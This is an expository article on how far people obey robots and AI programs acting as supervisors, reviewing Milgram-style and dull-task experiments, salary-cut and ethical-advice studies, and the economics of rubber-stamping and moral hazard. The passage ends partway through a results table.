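# Obedience to Robot and AI Supervisors, and the Moral Hazard It Creates

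## What authority, obedience and moral hazard mean when the supervisor is a machine

A machine supervisor is a robot, an algorithm or an AI agent (software that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps) that instructs people at work, evaluates them, or decides their rewards and sanctions. Ride-hailing firms already instruct and penalise drivers through software, and since the early 2010s researchers have tested in laboratories whether people obey a robot in such a role. The subject draws on the social psychology of obedience, best known for Stanley Milgram's shock experiments at Yale University in the early 1960s, and on economic research about who really controls a decision inside an organisation and how people behave when somebody else bears the consequences of their carelessness.

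Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, put a small robot in charge of a boring task. Volunteers at the University of Manitoba in Canada sat at a computer and changed file name endings from .jpg to .png, while a humanoid robot called Jim, 58 centimetres tall with a child-like voice, sat on a desk in the room. Two of the experimenters describe the set-up in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?*. They had told every volunteer twice aloud and once in writing that they could leave at any point. If a volunteer then asked to stop, the robot said, "Please continue. We need more data." This was the first of four prods, scripted sentences an experimenter uses to urge on a reluctant participant. The other three were firmer, ending with "The experiment requires that you continue." Volunteers argued with the robot and proposed compromises, and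 many then went back to their files. With the robot in charge, 46% of volunteers continued for the full 80 minutes, compared with 86% with a human experimenter.

Formal authority is the right to decide or to give orders, conferred by a role or an organisation. The experimenters had given the robot, Jim, the role of experimenter, so it had at least delegated authority. But a right to give orders has little effect if nobody accepts them. Under Herbert Simon's 1951 definition, which Aghion and Tirole quote in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), a boss exercises authority over a worker when the worker lets the boss choose the worker's actions within certain limits, which Simon called the "area of acceptance". Renaming files for ten minutes fell well inside that area for the Manitoba volunteers, and the prods tested whether continuing into the eightieth minute did too.

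Compliance means doing what someone asks, whether or not they have any authority. The volunteer who renames the first files without complaint complies. Obedience is narrower, since it requires an order from someone in authority and an inclination to do otherwise. It begins when the volunteer has asked to stop, hears the prod, and carries on. Deference means letting another's judgement replace one's own. A volunteer who hears "We haven't collected enough data yet" and concludes that the robot must know has deferred to it. Some of the Manitoba volunteers obeyed without deferring, since they carried on but said afterwards that the robot might have been broken. A driver who trusts a navigation app over her own hunch defers to it but isn't obeying it, because the app has no right to order her anywhere.

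### Formal and real authority

The economists Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. Suppose that a warehouse company's software ranks the staff and proposes dismissing one of them, and that a manager has to sign. She has formal authority. If she has looked into the case, she will overrule the proposal when she disagrees. If she hasn't, she knows only that the software has processed months of records that she has not, and that any other name she picked might be a worse choice. She therefore signs, and real authority passes to the software, or to whoever set its targets. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping, and in their model it is the best choice for an uninformed boss whose aims are close enough to the subordinate's.

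The mathematics is short. Let E be the probability that the boss learns which option is best, and e the probability that the subordinate does. The boss's favourite option is worth B to her. The subordinate's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α, a number between 0 and 1, measures how far their interests agree. Learning costs her g(E) in time and effort. Her expected payoff is then

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E).

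The middle term represents rubber-stamping. With probability (1 − E)·e, the manager knows nothing, the subordinate knows something, and the subordinate's choice goes through. She does best to investigate until the gain from a little more knowledge, (1 − αe)·B, equals the extra effort. That gain shrinks as e rises, so she has less reason to investigate when the machine is more dependable. To use invented numbers, if α is 0.9 and a human subordinate has a well-founded proposal half the time, the gain is 0.55B. With software that always has one, it falls to 0.1B.

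The model doesn't fit machines perfectly. A human subordinate who expects the boss to interfere puts less effort into finding good options, so in the model an overloaded boss loses control but gains initiative from her subordinate. Software works the same whether or not a manager overrules it, so that gain disappears. The model also assumes that the subordinate's favourite option never leaves the boss worse off than doing nothing, which is doubtful for dismissals. Aghion and Tirole discuss such a case in a footnote. If one option is harmful and the boss can verify the evidence, she can withhold approval until the subordinate has ruled that option out, but she can't verify a bare score that comes without reasons.

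### Milgram's experiment and its shorter successors

Rubber-stamping concerns a boss who accepts a proposal from below. For orders that come from above, the Manitoba experimenters took their procedure from Milgram.

In *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 from the New Haven area, including postal clerks, salesmen and engineers, for a supposed study of memory. Each man met an experimenter, played by a biology teacher in a grey technician's coat, and a mild-mannered 47-year-old accountant posing as another volunteer. A rigged draw made the real volunteer the "teacher" and the accountant the "learner", who was strapped into a chair in the next room with an electrode on his wrist. The teacher read out word pairs, tested the learner on them, and was told to give a shock for every wrong answer, each one step stronger than the last. The fake shock generator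 had 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts in 15-volt steps, with labels from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock" and "XXX" on the last two switches. To make it convincing, each teacher first received a real 45-volt shock on his own wrist. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering, and the experimenter told the teacher to treat no answer as a wrong answer. The learner pounded again at 315 volts and then made no further sound.

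A teacher who balked heard up to four prods in a fixed order: "Please continue", "The experiment requires that you continue", "It is absolutely essential that you continue", and "You have no other choice, you must go on." If he still refused, the session ended. He kept the $4.50 he was paid for turning up whatever he did, and there was no punishment for refusing. Even so, 26 of the 40 teachers (65%) went to 450 volts, and nobody stopped before 300. Milgram had asked fourteen Yale psychology students to predict how many would reach 450 volts, and the highest estimate was 3%. Many of the men who obeyed were visibly distressed. They sweated, trembled and stuttered, and some called the experiment senseless. They had not adopted the experimenter's view of what was right, though some may well have deferred to his assurance that the shocks did no permanent damage.

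The 65% figure comes from one of many versions of Milgram's experiment. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 of his conditions, with 740 participants, and found full obedience in 43.6% of cases. So it makes little sense to treat 65% as the human norm when judging how often people obey a robot. The useful comparison is with a human experimenter giving the same orders about the same task, which the Manitoba experiment included.

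Ethical objections now rule out Milgram's full procedure. In *Replicating Milgram*, Burger (2009) therefore stopped at 150 volts, where the teacher first hears the learner protest aloud in a later version of Milgram's experiment. Of Milgram's participants who went past that point, 79% continued to the end, so the choice at 150 volts gives a reasonable idea of what would have followed. Burger's 70 adults obeyed only slightly less often than Milgram's participants, and *Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?* (Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues, 2017) also found obedience close to the original level using Burger's procedure.

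Psychologists call these shortened versions "obedience lite", and their percentages need careful reading. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) reports that 36 of 40 participants (90%) in the usual role pressed all ten switches, reaching 150 volts. In Milgram's 1963 experiment, everyone reached 150 volts, though the learner had not yet made a sound by then.

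The Manitoba experiment used prods like Milgram's, but left out the harshest one and had no victim. Volunteers who obeyed were bored for 80 minutes, and nobody else was hurt. Moral hazard requires someone else to bear the consequences, so the experiment did not test for it.

### Moral hazard in two senses

In economics, moral hazard means taking less care, or more risk, because someone else bears part of the cost. Insurance is the standard example. Suppose careless parking will do $1,000 of damage to a car over the years, and parking carefully is $200 worth of trouble. An uninsured driver parks carefully. A driver who pays only a tenth of the damage would save just $100 by parking carefully, so he doesn't bother, and he and his insurer are together $800 worse off. The insurer would like to require careful parking in the contract, but it cannot see how he parks. Economists use the term "hidden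 action" for conduct that the person paying for it cannot fully observe.

People also use "moral hazard" loosely, for any situation that tempts someone to act wrongly. Milgram's experiment fits only this loose sense. The shocks supposedly hurt the learner, but the teacher hid nothing, since he announced every voltage aloud with the experimenter in the room. If anything tempted him, it may have been the thought that the experimenter would answer for the result. A more exact term is "responsibility shifting", which means feeling less answerable for an act, or escaping some of the blame for it, because another person or a machine took part.

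A machine supervisor can create moral hazard for the worker under it, the company that gives orders through it, and the person who is supposed to check its decisions.

The worker's case is the textbook form of moral hazard, in which an employer pays for effort that it can only partly see. Software that counts parcels makes some of that effort visible, but not the rest, such as care with a fragile parcel. Closer monitoring doesn't always help. Aghion and Tirole point out that it makes people behave better when everyone knows in advance what misconduct looks like, as with embezzlement. But when the worker's job is to find out what ought to be done, a boss who steps in more often gives him less reason to try.

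The company doesn't bear all the harm its decisions cause, such as injuries from too fast a pace or unfair dismissals. Much of it falls on workers. An executive can set a target in the software without ever voicing the order that results, and workers may never see the setting, so the hidden action here is the employer's.

Human review is a person's check of a machine's decision before or after it takes effect. A manager who signs dismissals has to do the tedious work of reading each file, but the dismissed worker bears most of the harm if the manager skips it, and her signature looks the same either way. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the boss collects the whole of B. A salaried manager might feel only a fraction s of it, which reduces her incentive to investigate to s·(1 − αe)·B. With the earlier invented figures and s at one tenth, this is 0.01B. Rubber-stamping was sensible for an owner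 who would live with the consequences, but for a salaried reviewer it is moral hazard in the strict sense.

### Three kinds of machine supervisor

A person in an adjacent room controlled Jim's speech and gestures, partly from prepared replies and partly on the spot, according to the experimenters' account quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Study suggests that you will obey your future robot boss*. Researchers call this method "Wizard of Oz". The experimenters told volunteers that the robot was highly advanced in artificial intelligence and needed "thinking time", which in fact gave the operator time to react. Other laboratory robots play a script. Experiments of this kind measure how people respond to a machine that they believe is acting on its own, but they don't show what orders a real autonomous system would give. They also leave some doubt about whom the volunteers obeyed. In a passage reproduced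 in UM Today's *Aye, robot* (2014), the Manitoba experimenters raise the possibility that people attribute the authority to a person rather than to the robot.

Management software, by contrast, typically has no face and does not argue. It assigns shifts and routes, tracks pace and flags people for discipline, using fixed rules or statistical scores, a practice called algorithmic management. It also has sanctions, which Jim lacked. A driver who ignores the app can lose income, whereas the volunteers lost nothing by walking out on the robot. This makes it harder to tell whether a driver who obeys accepts the app's authority or just needs the money.

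AI agents built on language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to generate text) can compose instructions as they go, answer a worker's objections, and act through e-mail, schedules and payment accounts. Their replies are not scripted, so two workers with the same complaint may get different answers. An agent might also yield to an objection. Jim's operator had to deliver fixed prods and could not yield, so the obedience rate measured that way is a poor guide to how often people would obey a supervisor that negotiates.

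Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please continue, we need more data*, compared robots with different bodies and different degrees of apparent autonomy, and found no evidence that either affected obedience. They suggest that the robot's perceived status as an authority may matter more. If so, a program with no body but a recognised position in a company could command as much obedience as a robot. But these results don't rule out an effect, and the comparisons all used a tedious laboratory task, with nobody's wages or job at stake.

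## Experiments in which a robot orders people to continue dull work

The Manitoba experimenters gave their volunteers more files than anyone could rename in the time allowed. The files came in successive batches of 10, 50, 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000, and volunteers did not know how many batches there were. Sessions lasted at most 80 minutes, so finishing all 6,660 files would have required renaming one every 0.7 seconds. A session could therefore end only when the volunteer quit or time ran out.

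### The Manitoba procedure and its numbers

Volunteers had some reason to think the work mattered. Two of the researchers write in a World Economic Forum article that they told volunteers the work would generate data for machine learning systems, which need many examples, and asked each person for as much data as they were willing to give. The volunteer worked at a computer while the experimenter sat at another desk in the room. For about half of the volunteers, the experimenter was a 27-year-old male actor in a lab coat. For the others, it was Jim, a Nao robot made by the French company Aldebaran.

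A volunteer who asked to stop heard up to four prods, starting with the mildest, "Please continue," and could leave only after refusing all four. If the volunteer went back to work before then, the sequence started over at the next attempt to quit. Someone who objected every ten minutes but gave way to the first prod each time would therefore still count as fully obedient.

Only the robot group heard a cover story. In passages reproduced by IEEE Spectrum, the experimenters say they claimed to be helping the engineering department test its new robot's "situational artificial intelligence". So the two groups differed in more than their supervisor. A volunteer with the robot, unlike one with the actor, might have stayed to see what the robot would do next or to avoid spoiling the test.

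With 27 volunteers in all, the published rates of 86% and 46% must mean that 12 of 14 people obeyed the human and 6 of 13 obeyed the robot. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples like these, puts the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large at 0.046, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05. If one more volunteer had disobeyed the human, or one fewer had disobeyed the robot, that probability would have been above 0.10. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 4 to 65 percentage points, and the interval for the robot's own rate runs from 23% to 71%.

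The direction of the result is more certain than its size, because volunteers also objected to the robot's orders more often and sooner than to the human's. *Placing robots in positions of authority* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013), the technical report that preceded the conference paper, limits the finding to "our particular robot". That limit is sensible because a child-sized robot with a child's voice is an unusual supervisor, and people might have obeyed a different robot more.

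### Robots with other bodies

The same laboratory used the file-renaming task in *Autonomy, Embodiment, and Obedience to Robots* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and Young, 2015), with a computer server fitted with sounds and lights, a disc-shaped robot like a robot vacuum cleaner, and a Nao. Of 32 volunteers, 44% stayed to the end.

In their longer 2016 paper, Geiskkovitch and colleagues compared several robots with a human experimenter. Obedience rates were 86% for the human, 46% for the Nao, 38% for the disc and 50% for the server. The first two match the 2013 percentages exactly, which suggests that the paper reused the human and Nao groups from the first experiment. If so, those groups are the same 27 people, and only the results for the other robots are new.

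The ranking of the three robots by obedience is weak evidence of a real difference between them. With 32 people split among three robots, each group had about eleven members, so the difference between 38% and 50% comes to roughly one person. The experimenters found no effect of the robot's body or its apparent autonomy, but groups this small can reveal only very large effects. Even if 5 of 11 people had obeyed one robot and 10 of 11 another, the difference would have missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

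Volunteers protested less when the robot seemed to act on its own than when somebody appeared to be controlling it. They argued hardest with the server, although half of them obeyed it. An obedience rate doesn't show these differences, because it counts a person who argued for an hour the same as one who carried on without protest.

### Radar images, civilians and cadets

The Manitoba measure is also coarse because it counts a volunteer who leaves after 79 minutes as disobedient, just like one who leaves after five. Haring and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, instead timed how long people continued after they first tried to stop.

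The volunteers practised finding hostile military vehicles in radar images. The images were blurry, the targets looked much like harmless vehicles, and each image contained zero to four targets. After each image, a coach called Alex announced how many targets the volunteer had found. The researchers told volunteers to practise until ready and then move on to a test with a pass mark of 850 points, but there was no test. Every 25 images, the computer showed an invented score slightly above the pass mark so that people would think they were ready. The researchers added these scores because, in pilot sessions without them, 20 people practised for 92 minutes on average, and some never tried to move on.

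When a volunteer pressed the button marked "Advance to Testing", the coach objected. The first prod was "Please continue with practice." In the fourth, the coach conceded that the volunteer's performance was sufficient but called further practice "absolutely essential". The fifth press ended the session. The robots ran on a program, with no hidden operator, and the human coach followed the same script. If a volunteer asked something the script did not cover, every coach stayed silent.

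The first experiment had 60 civilian volunteers from a university in the American Midwest. Their coach was a woman from the research team, a Nao, or a Roomba vacuum cleaner disguised with a printed shell and a camera. Half of the volunteers had the coach beside them, and half saw it over live video. The second experiment had 91 cadets at the US Air Force Academy. It added Baxter, a humanoid robot about six feet tall, as a coach, and the coach was always in the room. An earlier paper by the same team, published in 2019, used part of the cadet data, so it is not separate confirmation.

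The table gives average persistence between the first attempt to stop and the fifth, as Haring and colleagues measured it.

| Coach | Civilians: minutes | Civilians: images | Cadets: minutes | Cadets: images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 21.5 | 86 | 27.6 | 121 |
| Nao | 9.6 | 28 | 8.8 | 29 |
| Disguised Roomba | 9.8 | 32 | 11.4 | 42 |
| Baxter | not used | not used | 7.8 | 33 |

This evidence that people persist longer for a human is much stronger than the Manitoba result. Civilians persisted longer for the human coach than for either robot by about 1.4 standard deviations, and cadets did so by between 1.8 and 2.3. If the type of coach made no difference, gaps this large would occur in fewer than one in a thousand experiments.

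The cadet experiment also provides more evidence about the effect of a robot's body than the Manitoba comparisons could. The six-foot Baxter did no better than the 58-centimetre Nao, though given the uncertainty, it could have kept cadets going up to five minutes less or up to three minutes more. The human coach kept them going almost 19 minutes longer than the Nao, so any effect of the robot's body was small by comparison. Being in the room may have helped a little. Civilians persisted for an average of 15.6 minutes with a coach beside them and 11.7 with one on a screen, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

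Cadets learn to follow orders from their first weeks at the academy, but they did not obey the robots more readily than civilian students did. Averaged over the robots, civilians persisted for 9.7 minutes and cadets for 9.3. The cadets' human coach was in her fourth year, while most of the volunteers were in their first. Cadets recognise that kind of seniority, and the robots lacked it, which may partly explain why the human's lead over the robots was larger at the academy. The academy comparison was therefore between a senior colleague and a machine, and cadets might have persisted for less time with a human stranger.

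The researchers excluded seven of the original 74 civilians for not finishing within the hour, which probably matters as well. These seven were likely to be among the most persistent, or at least the slowest to feel ready. If more of them had the human coach, which seems likely because people practised much longer with her, the true gap among civilians is wider than the table shows.

It is unclear how much of the nine or ten minutes was due to the robots, because Haring and colleagues had no group that practised without a coach, a gap they list for later research. Some people would have continued after a plain message on the screen, or would have pressed the button and then changed their minds. The image counts also look less impressive than the minutes. With a Nao, people did 28 or 29 more images across all four prods, only slightly more than one block of 25, and the computer offered them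 a chance to stop at the end of each block.

### A Polish replication that also measured output

Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) went back to the dull task in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, a study at SWPS University in Poland. Some of the same researchers had also put a robot in charge of Milgram's shock procedure there. In the dull task, 63% of people obeyed Pepper, a wheeled humanoid robot about 1.2 metres tall, while 75% obeyed a human in the same role.

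The 12-point gap is much smaller than the 40-point gap in Manitoba, but the two results are compatible, because the Manitoba data were consistent with any gap of at least 4 points. A 12-point gap is also hard to distinguish from no gap, since it would take about 115 people in each group to reach significance at the 5% level. With 30 in each, the 95% interval would run from 11 points more obedience to the robot to 35 points more to the human. Unless the Polish groups were large, their obedience rates alone are weak evidence that Pepper had less authority than the human. The rates fit a pattern for which the radar experiments provide stronger evidence.

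People supervised by the human renamed 355 files on average, while those supervised by the robot renamed 224, or 37% fewer. The average time per file was 23 seconds under the human and 82 under the robot.

These figures can be consistent with the 80-minute limit on the Manitoba sessions, even though 224 files at 82 seconds each would take more than five hours and 355 files at 23 seconds each would take over two and a quarter hours. The average number of files multiplied by the average time per file need not equal the average session length. For example, one hypothetical worker under the robot might rename 440 files in 73 minutes, at 10 seconds each, while another renames 8 files in 20 minutes, at 150 seconds each, and quits. They would average 224 files and 80 seconds per file, which multiply to about five hours, but their average session would be 47 minutes. The slow worker accounts for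 75 of those 80 seconds despite renaming only 8 files, because the average counts both workers equally.

A few people who spent the session arguing with Pepper, or looking at it, could have raised the average a lot, so the average doesn't show that a typical person worked three and a half times more slowly for the robot. A median would be much less sensitive to those few people.

The file counts have a different weakness. People who quit early rename fewer files however fast they work, and more people quit under the robot. But quitting can explain only part of the shortfall. If everyone who stayed had worked at the same pace under either supervisor, and those who quit had renamed nothing, the robot group's average would have been 16% lower than the human group's, because 63 is 16% less than 75. The actual shortfall was 37%. The rest must come from slower work, unless those who quit under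 the human had done far more before leaving than those who quit under the robot.

The radar experiments did not find this. Volunteers who carried on for a robot coach identified targets as accurately as those who carried on for the human, and the cadets spent longer on each image with the Nao (18.5 seconds) than with the human (14.1 seconds). The difference is probably due to the purpose of the work. The radar volunteers expected a test, so careful practice was in their own interest. Renaming files well brings no such benefit, and a person who continues only because the supervisor says so can obey just by staying in the chair. This matters to any employer who pays by the hour, because most people in the Polish experiment kept working for the robot but did much less work.

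### What staying to the end measures

All these experiments treat persistence after an attempt to stop as a sign of authority. People might persist for other reasons, and some of these, such as payment, would raise the figures for human and robot supervisors alike. The civilians in the radar experiment received a single payment of $30, so another ten minutes of practice earned them nothing more, but a person might feel that $30 deserves a full hour, whoever the supervisor is. Payment could therefore explain why so many people persisted for a robot, but not why more persisted for a human.

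Politeness could explain both. The Manitoba actor sat through the session with his volunteer, and walking out on someone who asks you to stay is awkward. People apparently feel some of this awkwardness with a robot too, since they bargained with Jim and tried to persuade him. Personality scores did not consistently show whether manners or work habits kept people going. Among the civilians in the radar study who had a robot coach, more conscientious people persisted longer, but more agreeable people, who tend to avoid friction, did not. Haring and colleagues took this as a hint that a general work ethic mattered more than the wish to please. However, the link with conscientiousness did not appear among the cadets.

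Curiosity is harder to separate from obedience in the Manitoba study than in the radar experiments. The Manitoba volunteers had heard that the robot was an advanced prototype under test, and a hidden person chose some of its answers, so they may well have enjoyed arguing with it. The radar robots repeated a short script, so people had little to discover by staying, and they stayed only about ten minutes.

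People who suspect that a researcher is watching may be obeying the researcher rather than the robot, or may not want to look lazy, a worry that psychologists call evaluation apprehension. The radar experiments are a better test of the robot's own influence. The experimenter left the room when the robots took over and watched through a webcam on top of a monitor. Nobody had told the volunteers about this, and they behaved as if they thought they were alone. Some talked back to the robot in strong language. They still went on practising, so a robot can apparently prolong dull work even when people don't feel that a human is watching. But the volunteers knew that they were in an experiment and that the experimenter would return, which is hard to avoid in a laboratory.

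It is also unclear whether volunteers who persisted in the radar experiments were obeying. In the second prod, the coach told them that their performance could be improved, so someone who wanted to pass the test might have practised more because they trusted the advice, rather than because they were obeying an order against their wishes. This explanation is weaker for the third and fourth prods, in which the coach admitted that the volunteer was already good enough. Several volunteers said afterwards that the feedback had not helped them. Haring and colleagues suggest that unhelpful feedback may have damaged the robots' authority more than the human's, since people forgive machines less readily for poor performance. If so, volunteers obeyed the human more partly because they judged the robots less competent, and a robot that coached well might narrow the gap.

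The Manitoba task has less of this problem. Volunteers gained nothing from renaming another hundred files and had permission to leave. Many reminded the robot of this, then carried on.

A large online experiment distinguishes between doing what a robot asks and seeing it as an authority. For *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots*, Chang, Rea and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 researchers who had secretly operated robots in experiments about how they kept participants from noticing. The researchers said they limited what the robot could talk about, kept its reply times short and regular, made it move consistently, and restricted what it could sense. Chang and colleagues then had a Pepper robot do the opposite. It held open-ended conversations, answered after irregular delays, moved at uneven speeds, and seemed to know what people were doing without looking at them. The team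 showed 942 people videos of the robot and counted how many of its requests each viewer carried out.

Viewers complied with more requests when the robot behaved in these ways, but they rated its authority lower. This seems to conflict with the suggestion by Geiskkovitch and colleagues that a robot's perceived authority drives obedience. The two may still be compatible, because the viewers had not asked to stop anything. The experiment therefore measured compliance rather than obedience, and a request in a video is easier to go along with than a command to rename files for another hour. A language model can now give any machine supervisor open-ended conversation, which a hidden operator once had to supply or suppress. But the robot in the videos combined conversation with the three other behaviours, so the extra compliance cannot be attributed to conversation alone.

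## Experiments in which a machine orders people to harm or wrong someone

People who obeyed a robot in the dull-work experiments wasted only their own time. When the order is to hurt or cheat someone else, the person who obeys doesn't suffer for it, so the main reason to refuse is moral.

### A robot gives Milgram's orders

In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) put a humanoid robot in charge of the shortened "obedience lite" version of Milgram's procedure. Twenty people took orders from the robot and twenty from a professor. The shock generator had ten buttons and went up to 150 volts. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, the psychologists screened out volunteers who might know Milgram's work, and the robot kept strictly to a script.

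In each group, 18 of the 20 participants (90%) pressed all ten buttons. One person refused the professor at the seventh button and another at the ninth, and both people who refused the robot did so at the eighth.

The experiment by Grzyb and colleagues was too small to support their conclusion that it made no difference who gave the orders. In each group, 18 of 20 people obeyed, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 21 percentage points more obedience to the professor to 21 points more to the robot. With 18 people obeying the professor, the difference would have been statistically significant only if 11 or fewer had obeyed the robot. The 12-point gap that Maj and colleagues found with the dull task at the same university fits well within that interval. A 40-point gap, as in Manitoba, does not, so the experiment does count against a very large human advantage in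 this task.

The short scale could also hide a difference among the people who pressed every button, which statisticians call a ceiling effect. Some of them might have refused an eleventh button, but there is no way to tell how many would have done so under either supervisor. If Milgram had stopped his first experiment at 150 volts, the 26 men who went to the end would have looked just like the 14 who later refused. The ceiling effect is probably less severe in the Polish version, since Milgram's learner was still silent at 150 volts.

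As with the dull task, the obedience rate alone does not show how reluctant participants were. Two of the three Polish psychologists later compared participants who had taught the learner before examining him with others who only examined him. The obedience rates did not differ significantly, but those who had taught the learner needed significantly more prods.

### Embarrassing and improper requests

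Other researchers have used orders that are shameful or improper rather than painful. Schneeberger, Ehrhardt and colleagues (2019), in *Would you Follow my Instructions if I was not Human?*, gave 60 young women, most of them first-year psychology students, 18 tasks under the pretext of evaluating a creativity test. Each participant was alone in the laboratory and saw her instructor by video chat. The instructor was a woman for half of the participants and a virtual agent, an animated female character, for the other half.

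The first task was to write down words that rhyme with "tree". Later ones included dancing the chicken dance, galloping across the room like a horse, saying something really insulting to the instructor, and picking one's nose. The researchers had asked 24 other people to rate possible tasks from 1 (not uncomfortable) to 7 (very uncomfortable), and put the chosen ones in roughly ascending order. Women had rated the rhymes at 1.67 and the nose-picking at 5.92. The final task was to pocket a pen discreetly, which had to be done on the way out. Its rating was only 4.42, although it was the only task that amounted to theft.

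About 45% of the women completed all 18 tasks, whichever instructor they had, and the two groups reported similar stress and shame. With 30 women in each group, the true completion rates could still differ by about 25 percentage points in either direction.

Some of the tasks came from an earlier experiment by Isabelle Menne, in which a Nao robot or a human gave eight strange or shameful orders, such as tearing a page out of a book. Schneeberger and colleagues report that 77% of her participants carried out every order for the human and 76% did so for the robot. But people took longer to react to the robot's orders, perhaps because they were more reluctant or just more surprised.

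In *Will People Morally Crack under the Authority of a Famous Wicked Robot?*, Rea, Sciutti and Sandini (2018) used a geminoid, a robot built as a lifelike copy of a real person, in this case the well-known Japanese professor Hiroshi Ishiguro. It made 14 requests of increasing moral difficulty, repeating a request more insistently if someone did not comply at first. Most people hesitated and recognised the requests as inappropriate, but obeyed without changing their minds. However, a robot with a famous professor's face has some of his authority, and people might do less for one that does not look like anyone in particular.

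### An order to cut a single parent's pay

Four online experiments, with 1,701 participants in all, used a scenario closer to real management than the orders above, none of which a company's software would give. The scenario came from press reports that managers at the clothing company H&M had recommended laying off hundreds of mothers because they might be less flexible about their hours.

Participants played a human resources officer at a company in financial trouble. They had to recommend a salary cut of up to $5,000 for Jamie Williams, a 28-year-old assistant who earned $38,500 and was raising a two-year-old alone. The researchers left out information about Jamie's performance so that it could not justify a larger cut. After participants named a first figure, their supervisor told them that a single parent would probably be absent more often than other employees and that the cut should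 therefore be $4,151, nearly 11% of the salary. Participants then made their final recommendation.

The supervisor was either Alex Davie, a senior HR specialist, or CompNet, an AI program. Both had formal authority over participants, who saw their supervisor above them on an organisation chart and read that the supervisor would decide their evaluations, promotions and pay rises.

The researchers measured how far each participant moved towards the supervisor's figure:

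adherence = (final choice − initial choice) ÷ (supervisor's figure − initial choice).

Suppose someone first proposes a cut of $1,000, which is $3,151 below what the supervisor wants. If she raises it to $1,756, she has moved $756 of that $3,151, so her adherence is 0.24. Raising it to $1,977 would make her adherence 0.31. A score of 0 means she ignored the instruction, 1 means she adopted the supervisor's figure, and a negative score means she moved away from it.

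In the first experiment, average adherence was 0.24 with CompNet and 0.31 with Alex Davie, so neither supervisor moved people even a third of the way on average. For someone who started at $1,000, the human's order would cost Jamie about $220 more than the program's. The gap in adherence is about a quarter of a standard deviation, and chance alone would produce one this large in fewer than one in a hundred experiments. The experiment had no group that chose twice without an instruction in between, so some of the movement may not have been due to the supervisor.

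The fourth experiment replaced the imaginary Jamie with a partner who seemed to have real money at stake. The researchers paired online workers and let them chat for a few seconds so that each knew the other existed. Each participant then recommended a bonus of up to $1 for the partner, based on how well they expected the partner to do in a one-minute concentration task. A profile described the partner as an unemployed single parent with a child under three. After the first recommendation, the supervisor wrote that "single parents of young children are often tired or distracted" and suggested a bonus of 8 cents. The researchers had invented the profile and paid everyone the same amount.

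Adherence averaged 0.40 with the human supervisor and 0.29 with the AI. At those levels, a participant who first offered 50 cents, which the supervisor had given as the average bonus, would lower the offer to about 33 cents under the human and 38 cents under the AI. So the gap also appeared when the victim was real.

Participants in this experiment also believed that they could earn up to 20 cents if the bonus they recommended matched the partner's actual performance, so their choice was partly a forecast. Those who cut the bonus may have deferred to the supervisor's prediction rather than obeyed an order, and those who ignored the AI may have doubted its prediction rather than objected to discrimination.

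The researchers propose that the type of supervisor affects behaviour through perceived mind, meaning how far people believe that a supervisor can think, plan and feel. In the first experiment, participants credited CompNet with much less mind than Alex Davie, and those who credited their supervisor with more mind followed it further. The researchers estimated the effect through perceived mind at −0.14, twice the total gap of −0.07. Taken literally, this implies that people would have followed the program slightly more than the human if they had credited both with equal mind. But participants rated their supervisor's mind after making their decision, and someone who has just ignored a supervisor has a motive to think less of it.

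Two further experiments manipulated perceived mind directly. Giving the AI a human name, a human-sounding voice and a supposed ability to feel emotions made people credit it with more mind, but adherence was 0.27 with or without these features. Adherence to the human supervisor, Alex Davie, was 0.42 when Davie was described as having strong empathy and foresight, but only 0.26 when described as lacking both, no higher than for the AI. This supports the researchers' explanation for human supervisors, though participants may simply have doubted instructions from a boss who was bad at thinking things through.

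The human supervisor may also have seemed better informed. As the researchers acknowledge, participants could have assumed that Alex Davie had talked to Jamie and knew something that justified the cut, which they would not assume of a program.

The researchers also ran an exploratory analysis of which kinds of people reacted most differently to the two supervisors. The gap was widest among those who said they generally obey their leaders without question. It was also wider among older and more experienced workers and, more surprisingly, among people optimistic about AI. A habit of obeying human bosses may therefore not carry over to a machine.

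### The same gap for good advice

Every instruction in the salary and bonus experiments was unethical, so the results do not show whether people resisted the AI because its order was wrong or because it came from an AI. Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024), in *Ethical behavior recommendations proposed by AI supervisors are less likely to be followed*, tested supervisors who recommend doing good. Their six main experiments had 1,463 participants, and their pilot studies had another 179. A journal version followed in 2025 as *Employees adhere less to advice on moral behavior from artificial intelligence supervisors than human*.

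Participants imagined they worked for a company and received advice from a human manager or an algorithm. In most of the experiments, this supervisor also evaluated their performance. The supervisor recommended volunteering for 416 hours a year, walking 14,000 steps a day for charity, or donating 5,600 yuan out of a 10,000-yuan bonus. Participants stated their plans before and after the advice, and the psychologists calculated the same adherence ratio. These were recommendations rather than orders, and the message about walking stated that people remained free to choose, so the experiments measure compliance more than obedience.

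The table gives average adherence in all ten online experiments, starting with the four on salaries and bonuses.

| What the supervisor wanted | Participants | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut a single parent's salary | 491 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| The same, by voice message | 443 | 0.37 | 0.27 for both versions of the AI |
| The same, with two kinds of human | 447 | 0.42 or 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Give a single parent a very low bonus | 320 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
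| Volunteer for the environment | 176 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Walk for charity | 172 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Donate to a team member in need | 250 | 1.02 | 0.67 |
| Donate after an earthquake, as part of one's evaluation | 272, including those not evaluated on it | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Donate for a child's operation | 269 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
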